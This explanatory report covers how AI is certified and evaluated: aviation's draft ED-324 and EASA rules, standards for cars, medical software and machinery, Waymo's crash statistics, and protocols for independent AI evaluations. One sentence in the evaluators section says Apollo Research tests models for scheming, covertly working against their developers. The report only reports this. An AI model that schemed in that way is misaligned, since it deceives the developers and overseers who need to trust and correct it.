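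A camera in the aircraft's nose feeds a network that outlines the runway on the pilot's screen. The pilot flies the approach and still has the usual instruments. The safety team asks what would happen if the outline appeared around a taxiway, where other aircraft may be moving. The pilot would probably notice, but late and at a busy moment, so the team grades the failure as major and assigns the network level C. If an autopilot followed the same network's outline with nobody watching, the same mistake could destroy the aircraft. The network would then need level A, and ED-324 would not apply.

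Next, the team writes down the operating conditions (the operational design domain). Here they are daylight, no snow, visibility of at least 6 kilometres, runways at least 45 metres wide, and distances of up to 3 nautical miles from the runway. The network receives only pixels, so the team must translate these conditions into properties of images. If the camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a 45-metre runway 3 nautical miles away is about 28 pixels wide. The network must therefore work on runways as narrow as 28 pixels, in images with any glare, haze or raindrops that the conditions allow.

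The team can then specify the data. Satellite pictures are plentiful but, as *LARD* points out, they show runways from a different angle than a forward-looking camera does. Suppose the team distinguishes four kinds of light, five distances, three levels of haze and three runway surfaces. That makes 180 combinations, and each needs enough images. Some are rare, so filming only the landings that happen to take place would leave gaps. The team also keeps all images of certain airports out of training and uses them only for the final test, because the network could otherwise score well by recognising hangars it saw in training.

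Suppose the team films 300 approaches at those airports and the network never outlines the wrong strip. At ten frames a second, a 77-second approach gives 770 images, so the 300 approaches give 231,000. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent tests. It is safer to count each approach as one test, in which case the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% per approach. Under the guidance, a major failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

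Testing the network on more images will hardly close a gap of that size. The team can add a check that removes the outline when it disagrees with satellite navigation, and show that the network and the check rarely fail together. This helps with the failure rate of the whole system, but the team must still do the level C work. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower a machine learning component's assurance level just because the component is part of a larger system.

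Finally, the team freezes the model, writes an exact description of it and installs it on the aircraft's computer. That computer may store the parameters less precisely, which could move the outline by a few pixels. Software engineers can confirm that the code matches the description, but this check doesn't show whether the shift matters, so the team has to test performance again on the integrated system.

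The regulator receives the hazard assessment, the operating conditions, the test results and a comparison of the trained and installed versions of the model. It also receives records that link the installed model to a particular training run and set of images. If something goes wrong, an investigator can use these records to check whether, for example, every training image with low sun came from one airport. *LARD 2.0* (2026) offers a public benchmark for landing systems that can complement this evidence. But a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how a system will perform on an aircraft whose camera or operating conditions differ from those in the benchmark.

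### The FAA wants more attention to the finished model

The FAA worries that the draft emphasises how developers build a model more than how the deployed model performs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in meetings with industry, the FAA has described characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate. These characteristics include the expected error, the statistical confidence in the outputs and the sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA also wants to know how a model behaves outside its intended conditions. The runway team would have to find out what the network outlines when given an image of a snow-covered runway or a motorway.

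This criticism is reasonable, because a careful team can follow every step and still produce a poor model. The draft does require tests of the trained model and of the installed constituent, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The process evidence is also hard to do without, because an examiner who only ran the finished detector on supposedly new images could not tell whether some of them had been in the training data, or how far to trust a good score.

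The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a different objection. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems, whose decision-making people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. EASA asks for explanations suited to engineers and to pilots, but it accepts that full insight into a model may be impossible and expects extra safety measures in that case. A runway detector could satisfy ED-324 and still be too opaque for the association to accept.

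### What MLEAP contributed

An objective such as "show that the model is robust" is hard to meet without an agreed way to measure robustness. EASA therefore managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), funded by the EU's research programme. The aircraft safety company Airbus Protect, the software company Numalis and France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, carried out the research. Measurement laboratories such as LNE specialise in determining how far a measurement can be trusted, which is much of the difficulty in measuring robustness.

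The project studied three properties.

- **Representative data.** The images should match the conditions in which the detector will work, including the rare combinations.
- **Generalisation.** The detector should do about as well on new images as on those in the test. One of EASA's objectives asks for a bound on the difference.
- **Robustness.** A small change, such as slightly more glare, should not move the outline to another part of the picture.

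Evidence of generalisation can take the form of a simple bound on a model's error rate. If a team tests a finished model on *n* independent images, then with 95% confidence the true error rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). For 10,000 images, that adds about 1.2 percentage points. The bound holds for any network design, but only if the test images are a random sample of the images the camera will capture, so its reliability depends on the evidence that the test data are representative.

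According to EASA, the consortium tried methods on complex aviation cases, identified some useful methods and tools, and proposed a general development pipeline that implements the W-shaped process. EASA used early findings in its 2024 guidance and planned to use the final report in its rulemaking and its work with the standards committee.

MLEAP did not settle how an applicant should meet each objective. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still calls this an open question, since EASA does not specify tools or processes. That leaves room for better methods, but two companies could satisfy the same objective with evidence of quite different strength, and the regulator's staff would have to notice the difference.

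### EASA's rules, and how a standard gains force

Regulators take part in the committee that writes ED-324, but EASA does not write it. EASA's own task is to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law. Article 108 of the Act links the two by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

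The proposal uses a second scale, which is easy to confuse with assurance levels A to E. EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship to the people using it:

| AI level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to take in information or decide |
| 2 | Works with a person, and makes some decisions or takes some actions under that person's oversight |
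| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

The runway detector would be at AI level 1 because it assists a pilot, and at assurance level C because of the possible consequences of a wrong outline.

EASA's proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised learning. A company that uses unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, could therefore have to meet EASA's requirements without help from this standard. EASA and ED-324 agree on learning in service. EASA told Halldale that it would not allow such learning in certified environments, and that companies would have to introduce updated models through controlled changes.

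The first proposal is a general framework, and a second, which EASA planned for 2026, will connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 14 regulations and three other regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, covering subjects from aircraft design to ground handling. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses.

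Unlike the harmonised standards that support the AI Act, an aviation industry standard gains its force when the regulator names it in official guidance as an acceptable means of compliance, which is a method for showing that a legal requirement is met. EASA and the FAA both did this for DO-178C. As with harmonised standards, a company may use another method if it can defend it. The regulator examines the evidence either way, so a maker cannot approve its own runway detector by declaring that it followed ED-324.

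EUROCAE wants the same recognition for ED-324, and its *Annual Report 2025* notes that NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft. But EASA has set conditions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, cover the whole path from requirements to installed model, and reflect broad industry experience. EASA also worries that ED-324 will come too late to support its rules. If only one of the two regulators accepted the standard, or if they added different conditions, a company might have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same detector.

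### Seven years of drafting

The committee began work in June 2019. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. A public consultation, announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), followed in August and September.

The publication date has slipped repeatedly. In June 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first version. By the middle of 2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. The committee told the FAA in August 2025 that it was aiming for June 2026, and the annual report later gave the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and lists a meeting on 7 December.

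Machine learning is only part of the reason for this slow pace. EUROCAE set up a group in 2024 to revise the hardware standard DO-254, which dates from 2000, and expects to publish the revision in 2028. Aviation standards need agreement among rival companies and the regulators that will have to defend the result after an accident. Still, the delay matters more for AI because the technology changes faster. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on advanced automation. The committee plans to publish its own report on reinforcement learning in June 2027.

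In the meantime, regulators approve systems case by case. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a set of extra requirements the agency can impose when its normal specifications do not cover something new. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first European applications might be systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun.

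In the United States, Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins and the FAA chose this function as a low-risk trial. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice.

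The network also replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power. Testers could presumably run that algorithm to get reference answers for as many flights as they liked. The runway team has no such algorithm, so someone must establish where the runway is in each test image. No one can generate real low-sun landings in haze on demand, either.

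## How is AI assessed in road vehicles, medicine and industrial machinery?

Aviation regulators are starting with functions that a pilot can ignore. On American roads, the robotaxi company Waymo already gives more than half a million rides a week in driverless cars (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Hospitals use AI to read scans, and some factories use it near machines that can crush a hand.

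Committees in all three sectors have kept their old safety standards and written extra documents about AI. The sectors differ more in the evidence that people outside the manufacturer can see. Cars have crash records and some medical software has clinical trials, but machinery has very little such evidence.

### Car standards cover faults, misjudgements and machine learning

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers faults in road vehicles, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. Together these ratings give a level from A to D, with D requiring the most careful work. A robotaxi has no driver to keep control, so its hazards tend to get higher levels than the same hazards in an ordinary car. The assessor of a level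 D system must come from outside the department that built it, but can work for the same company.

A car can also cause harm when every part is working, for example if its vision system mistakes a pale lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of harm. Developers list conditions that might lead the car to misjudge a situation, test the car in those conditions, and then search for conditions they haven't listed. They must also define and justify how much remaining risk they will accept.

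Waymo's recent trouble in California seems to be of this second kind, since the state's Department of Motor Vehicles described cars that misread a situation rather than cars with broken parts. Sataua reports that the department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of them had entered a construction closure on 5 November, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then issued two safety recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

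ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It explains how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, judge whether the data are complete, and design the rest of the vehicle so that a wrong output does less harm. It also covers testing and the evidence that an assurance case needs. It leaves out the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, on which self-driving cars rely heavily. The document is a "publicly available specification", which needs less consensus than a full standard and which ISO must replace or withdraw within six years. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it.

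UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Under the standard, the developer writes an assurance case, which the car industry calls a safety case, and an independent assessor checks it for flaws. The standard lists many things a developer might forget to consider. Once the cars are on the road, the developer also keeps measuring whether the assumptions in the case still hold. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so an assessor could find the case complete and still think the car too dangerous.

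### How governments approve self-driving cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that an automated car could meet all these standards and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. States decide which companies may run driverless cars on their roads.

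The European Union requires an authority to approve each type of vehicle before sale. Its rules for fully automated vehicles require driving tests and documents from the manufacturer showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. The testing companies discussed below often do the technical work for these authorities.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, such as EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. The second is a global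 technical regulation for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, which must still write it into their own law.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists what a manufacturer has to do:

- run a safety management system that covers the whole life of the product, and have it audited
- show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that the system is safe and obeys traffic law
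- show that its test tools, including simulators, are credible
- record safety data in each vehicle
- monitor and report how the vehicles perform after sale

UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. That would be unusually quick for a UN Regulation, since the UN's 2020 rules on automated lane keeping took about seven months.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single performance figure. The draft's main criterion is that the system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global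 regulation on automated driving systems*. Each manufacturer has to turn that phrase into something measurable, and an authority has to decide whether it did so honestly. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### Why test driving cannot settle the question

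A simpler way to assess self-driving cars would be to test them on the road until their safety was clear. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive.

The earlier rule for failure-free tests also applies to miles driven. If a company wants 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer than *r* deaths per mile, the cars must drive ln 20 / *r* miles, or about 3/*r*, without a death.

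In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Even this shows only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. Showing that they are better takes much longer if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a fleet would need to drive to show a 20% improvement with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real.

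| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 65 million |

The most serious events are the rarest, so measuring how often they happen takes the most driving. A large improvement can be detected with less. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles of driving would give a good chance of showing that the fleet's rate was lower.

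Strictly speaking, a company that retrains its software has to start counting miles again. It also can't collect the miles before approval without putting unproven cars on public roads. The UN rules therefore combine several kinds of evidence. A simulator can produce a thousand cases of children running out from behind parked vans in an afternoon, but the results are only useful to the extent that the simulator resembles real children, vans and cameras, so the rules also require proof that test tools are credible.

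### What the crash records of driverless cars show

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock doubted that any fleet could drive such distances. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance in the RAND calculation.

Waymo publishes its own comparison of these cars with human drivers in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury (about 180, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate) and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about 3, compared with about 58). A count of 3 is small enough for chance to affect it, but the true reduction in serious crashes is very probably above 80%.

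Waymo rightly draws no conclusion about deaths alone, because it has driven too few miles. The 275 million miles would have to be free of deaths, and the national death rate used to calculate that figure includes rural roads and freeways, which differ a lot from the city streets in Waymo's comparison.

The analysis comes from Waymo, which sells the rides, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash counts come from federally required reports, Waymo publishes the data files, and its researchers described the methods in peer-reviewed journals. Some choices still affect the result. For example, police never hear of about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

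In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, describes its own study of several companies' federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with events that were not real crashes. They judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates per million miles.

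| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Overall reduction | 82% | 68% |
| Reduction in San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

The two sets of figures measure different things, so they need not match. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. Some of it may arise because Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

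IIHS depended on Waymo for the number of miles driven, because companies must report crashes to the federal government but not mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but the other companies do not, so nobody outside those firms can calculate how often their cars crash. IIHS concluded that the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different problem with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by earlier versions may be of little use in judging the current one. Waymo replies that researchers have long pooled different versions when they study technologies such as automatic braking, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. The pooled figure is good evidence that Waymo's process for developing and releasing software has worked so far, but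 it cannot rule out that the latest release is worse.

The comparison also does not cover the problem that led to the California ban. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets, because it has driven too little on freeways. The company says none of the recent incidents caused a collision or injury, so they would not count as crashes even if freeways were included. Crash statistics omit cases where a car drives into a construction site and endangers workers but stops in time.

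Waymo also compares its cars with a different benchmark from the one in the UN rules. Its benchmark is all the driving in an area, including by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, while the benchmark in the UN rules is a competent and careful driver. Waymo has used a model of an attentive, sober driver in other research, but says that nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate.

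### Medical software

Most safety work on medical devices is based on ISO 14971, whose third edition dates from 2019. The manufacturer lists a device's hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks and checks whether those that remain are acceptable. For AI software that reads mammograms, the hazards include a missed tumour and a false alarm that leads to a needless biopsy. The standard requires the manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

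IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, governs how companies develop medical software. It puts software in class A if a failure cannot lead to injury, class B if a failure could cause a minor injury, and class C if a failure could cause a serious injury or death. Developers must document the design of class C software in the greatest detail. For neural networks, the standard has the same weakness as aviation's software standard.

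British and American standards bodies addressed part of this gap in 2023 with BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It covers hazards that a traditional device engineer might overlook, such as unrepresentative training data, wrong labels, and doctors who trust the output too much. It adds no requirements, so a manufacturer can use it to find risks but cannot earn a certificate for following it. ISO has since begun work on an international version.

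In Europe, notified bodies assess most of this software, as one did for Vara's mammogram reader. In 2024, their trade association, Team-NB, adopted a shared questionnaire on AI, which gives makers an idea of what assessors will ask about data, training and testing. Notified bodies generally do not consider software certifiable if it keeps learning after sale, unless the maker can keep it within validated limits.

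In the United States, the FDA reviews the device itself. It keeps a list of recognised standards, including ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, and a company can declare that it follows one of them instead of submitting some of the underlying data. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules on manufacturing quality have also incorporated ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for device makers, so a voluntary international standard has become binding on companies that sell devices in the US. None of these standards specifies how many tumours a program must find. The FDA's reviewers judge performance case by case, often by comparing the new device with one already on the market.

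Frequent updates would overwhelm this system if each one needed a new review. The FDA can therefore approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In this plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company wants its mammogram-reading program to work with a new brand of X-ray machine. Its plan could allow retraining on images from that machine if the new version finds at least as many cancers as the old one in a set of images kept out of training. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. The plan wouldn't cover extending the program to ultrasound scans. Similarly, the AI Act doesn't count changes as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.

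These plans come closer to setting a pass mark than any of the standards do, because the company commits in advance to a test and a threshold. The test's reliability depends largely on the images the company holds back for it. If the company tries twenty versions on the same images and releases the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck.

### A trial with 106,000 women

A hospital that buys a certified AI mammogram reader still does not know whether its radiologists will find more cancers with it. Researchers in Sweden tested this in a trial of about 106,000 women. They randomly assigned each woman to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read the images, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the examinations by risk. Based on this sorting, one radiologist read most of the examinations and two read those with the highest risk.

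Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

The researchers had to wait for these percentages because they also needed to count the cancers that screening missed, which doctors diagnosed later, before the next screening was due. The AI group had 12% fewer of these missed cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists with AI do at least as well with much less work. It is weaker evidence that women are better off, since some of the additional cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

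Checking conformity with ISO 14971 or IEC 62304 could not have produced any of these figures, because a maker's risk file does not show how radiologists behave when a program labels an image as normal. The trial assigned women to AI-supported screening at random, so its result is also more reliable than that of PRAIM, the German study that Vara cites.

But a trial has a narrow scope too. This one tested one program in one country's screening service, and a radiologist looked at every examination, so its results don't apply to software that clears examinations by itself. It also took years, and the makers of such programs released new versions in that time. A notified body or the FDA can review a new version in months, and also checks things a trial would barely cover, such as whether the maker can trace a fault and warn its customers.

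### Machinery and process plants

IEC 61508 is the parent standard for electronic systems that keep machines and industrial plants safe. ISO 26262 and the standards for chemical plants and some machine controls derive from it. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, defines four safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail. For a function in constant use, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2010 text hardly mentions AI, but its table of software techniques advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

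A metal press might have a camera that should stop it whenever a worker's hand comes too close. If the camera has to meet level 2 and workers reach in ten times an hour, the network may miss no more than one hand in ten million. By the 3/*r* rule, showing this through tests alone would take about 30 million independent trials without a miss, which is more than any manufacturer will run. The trials would also have to include gloves, tools, shadows and oil on the lens in realistic proportions.

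The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which AI and safety functions can be related.

- **AI performs the safety function.** The camera in the example does this.
- **A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls.** An AI program runs the press, and a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening, stops it when a hand breaks a beam.
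- **Engineers use AI to develop a safety function.** A language model writes part of the code for a conventional controller.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers can show its safety with existing standards, can do so with additional methods, or have no known way of doing so. Large neural networks will rarely fall into the first class.

For the press, the second arrangement is much easier to assess, because the assessor can largely ignore the AI and examine the light curtain with decades-old methods. A chemical plant can similarly let AI adjust a reactor's temperature while a conventional switch shuts the reactor down at a set pressure. This approach works only when a simple device can detect the danger. A light curtain can detect a hand, but no simple device can tell a construction closure from an open lane, which is one reason self-driving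 cars are much harder to assess.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements and nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC registered as a project in May 2024, contains the requirements. Part 2 contains guidance. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. In August, BSI still listed TR 5469, published in 2024, as current.

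From January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require a notified body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve. Assessors may well have only a technical report and a set of drafts to work from at first.

There is little public evidence on how AI performs in industrial machinery. Crash reports for driverless cars are public, and researchers publish trials of medical software, but a factory's record of near misses normally stays with the factory and its insurer. Machines also vary so much that a failure rate from one plant may not apply to another. The certifier's opinion therefore counts for more than in the other two sectors, and outsiders have less evidence to check it against.

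### What the certifiers sell

Companies with a century of experience testing boilers, lifts and electrical goods now offer AI assessments. Several certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. They have had to write many of the criteria for AI products themselves.

**UL Solutions**, an American testing company, offers assessments related to UL 4600. It also certifies products that contain AI against its own document, UL 3115, which covers areas such as robustness, transparency and human oversight. UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that publishes UL 4600, is a major shareholder in UL Solutions, so it has a financial interest in demand for assessments.

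**The TÜV companies** are separate firms, mostly German, with a common origin in boiler inspection. Several of them set up a joint company, TÜV AI.Lab, in 2023 to develop ways of testing AI. TÜV AUSTRIA went further towards testing products. In 2021, it worked with Johannes Kepler University in Linz to publish a catalogue of audit questions for machine learning, at first for low-risk uses of supervised learning. In a 2023 paper, Nessler and colleagues, who worked on this scheme, argued that certifying an AI system requires a precise definition of where it will be used, a minimum performance based on the risk, and a statistical test on examples drawn at random from that use. Independent evaluators do similar work, but without the requirement that a system reach a minimum score.

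**DNV**, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, published DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, in 2023. It calls for an assurance case covering the whole system, such as a ship with automated navigation, not only the model inside it. DNV also sells assessments against the practice.

All these firms are paid by the companies they assess, and they profit when customers or lawmakers expect a certificate. Their judgments can still be sound, because they employ engineers who know how presses and ships fail, and a scandal would damage a reputation built over a century. But a client can take its business elsewhere, and assessment reports are usually confidential, so a buyer normally sees a certificate or mark without the test results behind it. A scheme that followed Nessler and colleagues' proposal and published the error rate, sample size and test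 conditions would be far more useful to a hospital or factory.

The following table sets the three sectors side by side.

| | Road vehicles | Medicine | Machinery and process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety standards | ISO 26262 (2018), ISO 21448 (2022), UL 4600 (2023) | ISO 14971 (2019), IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | IEC 61508 (2010) |
| AI document | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), marked for revision | BS/AAMI 34971 (2023), guidance only | ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), with TS 22440 in preparation |
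| Who checks | Approval authorities in Europe; the maker itself in the US | Notified bodies in the EU; the FDA in the US | The maker or a certifier; in the EU, a notified body for some machine learning from 2027 |
| What they check | Safety management, the safety case and selected tests | The quality system, the risk file and clinical evidence | The design and failure rate of each safety function |
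| Who sets the pass mark | Mostly the maker | The maker, subject to review | The standard, through safety integrity levels |
| Outside evidence | Crash records, with mileage only from Waymo | Clinical trials of some products | Very little in public |

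## What does an independent AI evaluation protocol specify?

Unlike most certifiers, independent evaluators usually publish a number, such as the percentage of questions a model answered correctly. The number depends on the protocol as well as the model, since a different prompt, a larger computing budget or a more lenient grader can change it by ten points or more. Anyone relying on the number needs to know how the evaluator obtained it.

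### Who runs the tests

Governments run some of the best-known evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests, among other things, whether models can break into simulated computer networks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Anyone can download and run that model because it is open-weight, so testers don't need the developer's permission, as they would to test a closed model before its release.

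Outside government, the non-profit METR estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, and the company Irregular sets them hacking challenges. Researchers at Princeton tested how consistently 14 models behave, using more than 500 runs of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the results.

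OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts evaluators' claims into three kinds: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand a certain attack, or that it does better than another model under equal conditions. These claims need different tests. Testers checking whether a model could help someone make a virus should give it every reasonable advantage, including switching off the filters that block such requests, but they have to leave the filters on when testing whether the filters work.

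### From a question to a test

Two closely related documents give detailed guidance on protocols. CAISI wrote the first, the draft NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until 31 March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

The second is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The document builds on NIST's draft and adds more advice for third-party evaluators. Both documents are voluntary and focus on automated tests, in which software marks the answers.

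Suppose one of these institutes wants to know whether a new language model could help hospital pharmacists check prescriptions. The example and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the Network's guidance.

**Objective.** The institute writes down why it is testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) passes on advice from the French institute, INESIA, to start with the decision the work will inform and ask which results would change it. Here, a health service has to decide whether to try the model in one hospital. The Network also considers it best practice to agree on the experiments and a draft of the report before testing begins. Otherwise, the testers could pick the analysis they like best after seeing the results.

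The **construct** is the ability the test is meant to measure. The institute defines it as the ability to tell, from a list of a patient's medicines and illnesses, whether a new drug would be dangerous and what to prescribe instead, because "medical knowledge" would be too vague. Noticing a danger and finding an alternative are separate skills, so the institute measures them separately. The definition leaves out children's doses, so the report should draw no conclusions about them.

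**Choice of test.** The institute finds an existing test with 800 questions, which is the kind of case the Network's advice covers. The institute records what the makers say the test measures, reads some of the questions and checks their difficulty. If every recent model scores between 97% and 99%, the test is saturated and no longer distinguishes good models from one another. The institute also needs a human baseline, because a model's score of 90% would be impressive if pharmacists score 75% and worrying if they score 98%.

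**Validity check.** The institute could check construct validity by seeing whether models that score higher on the test also catch more of the errors pharmacists found in last year's prescriptions. The Network warns that automation can reduce validity because it favours whatever software can score easily. A program can check whether the model chose the right drug from four options, but it is much harder to check whether a busy nurse would understand the model's warning.

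### Prompts and elicitation

In the next step, elicitation, the testers try different instructions, answer formats and settings to see which work best. If they do this on the questions that produce the final score, they partly select the prompt that happens to suit those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. Testers use two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. The institute could use 5 of its 800 questions for exploration and 595 for tuning, and leave 200 untouched until the end.

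These shares would work poorly for a small benchmark. With only 200 questions, the final set would contain 40 to 60, too few for a precise score. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. An evaluator with thousands of questions could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final score.

Whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the objective. The Network wants evaluators to score all models in the same way, but it is more flexible about how they obtain the answers. If the health service plans to use one standard prompt, the institute should give that prompt to every candidate. If it wants to know the most a model can do, a fixed prompt may favour the model it happens to suit.

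The testers should also record which company's servers ran the model, how much reasoning they allowed, and whether safeguards were on, because these settings affect the result. Two providers can run the same model with different abilities. Answers can still vary when the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, because the way a provider groups requests can change them.

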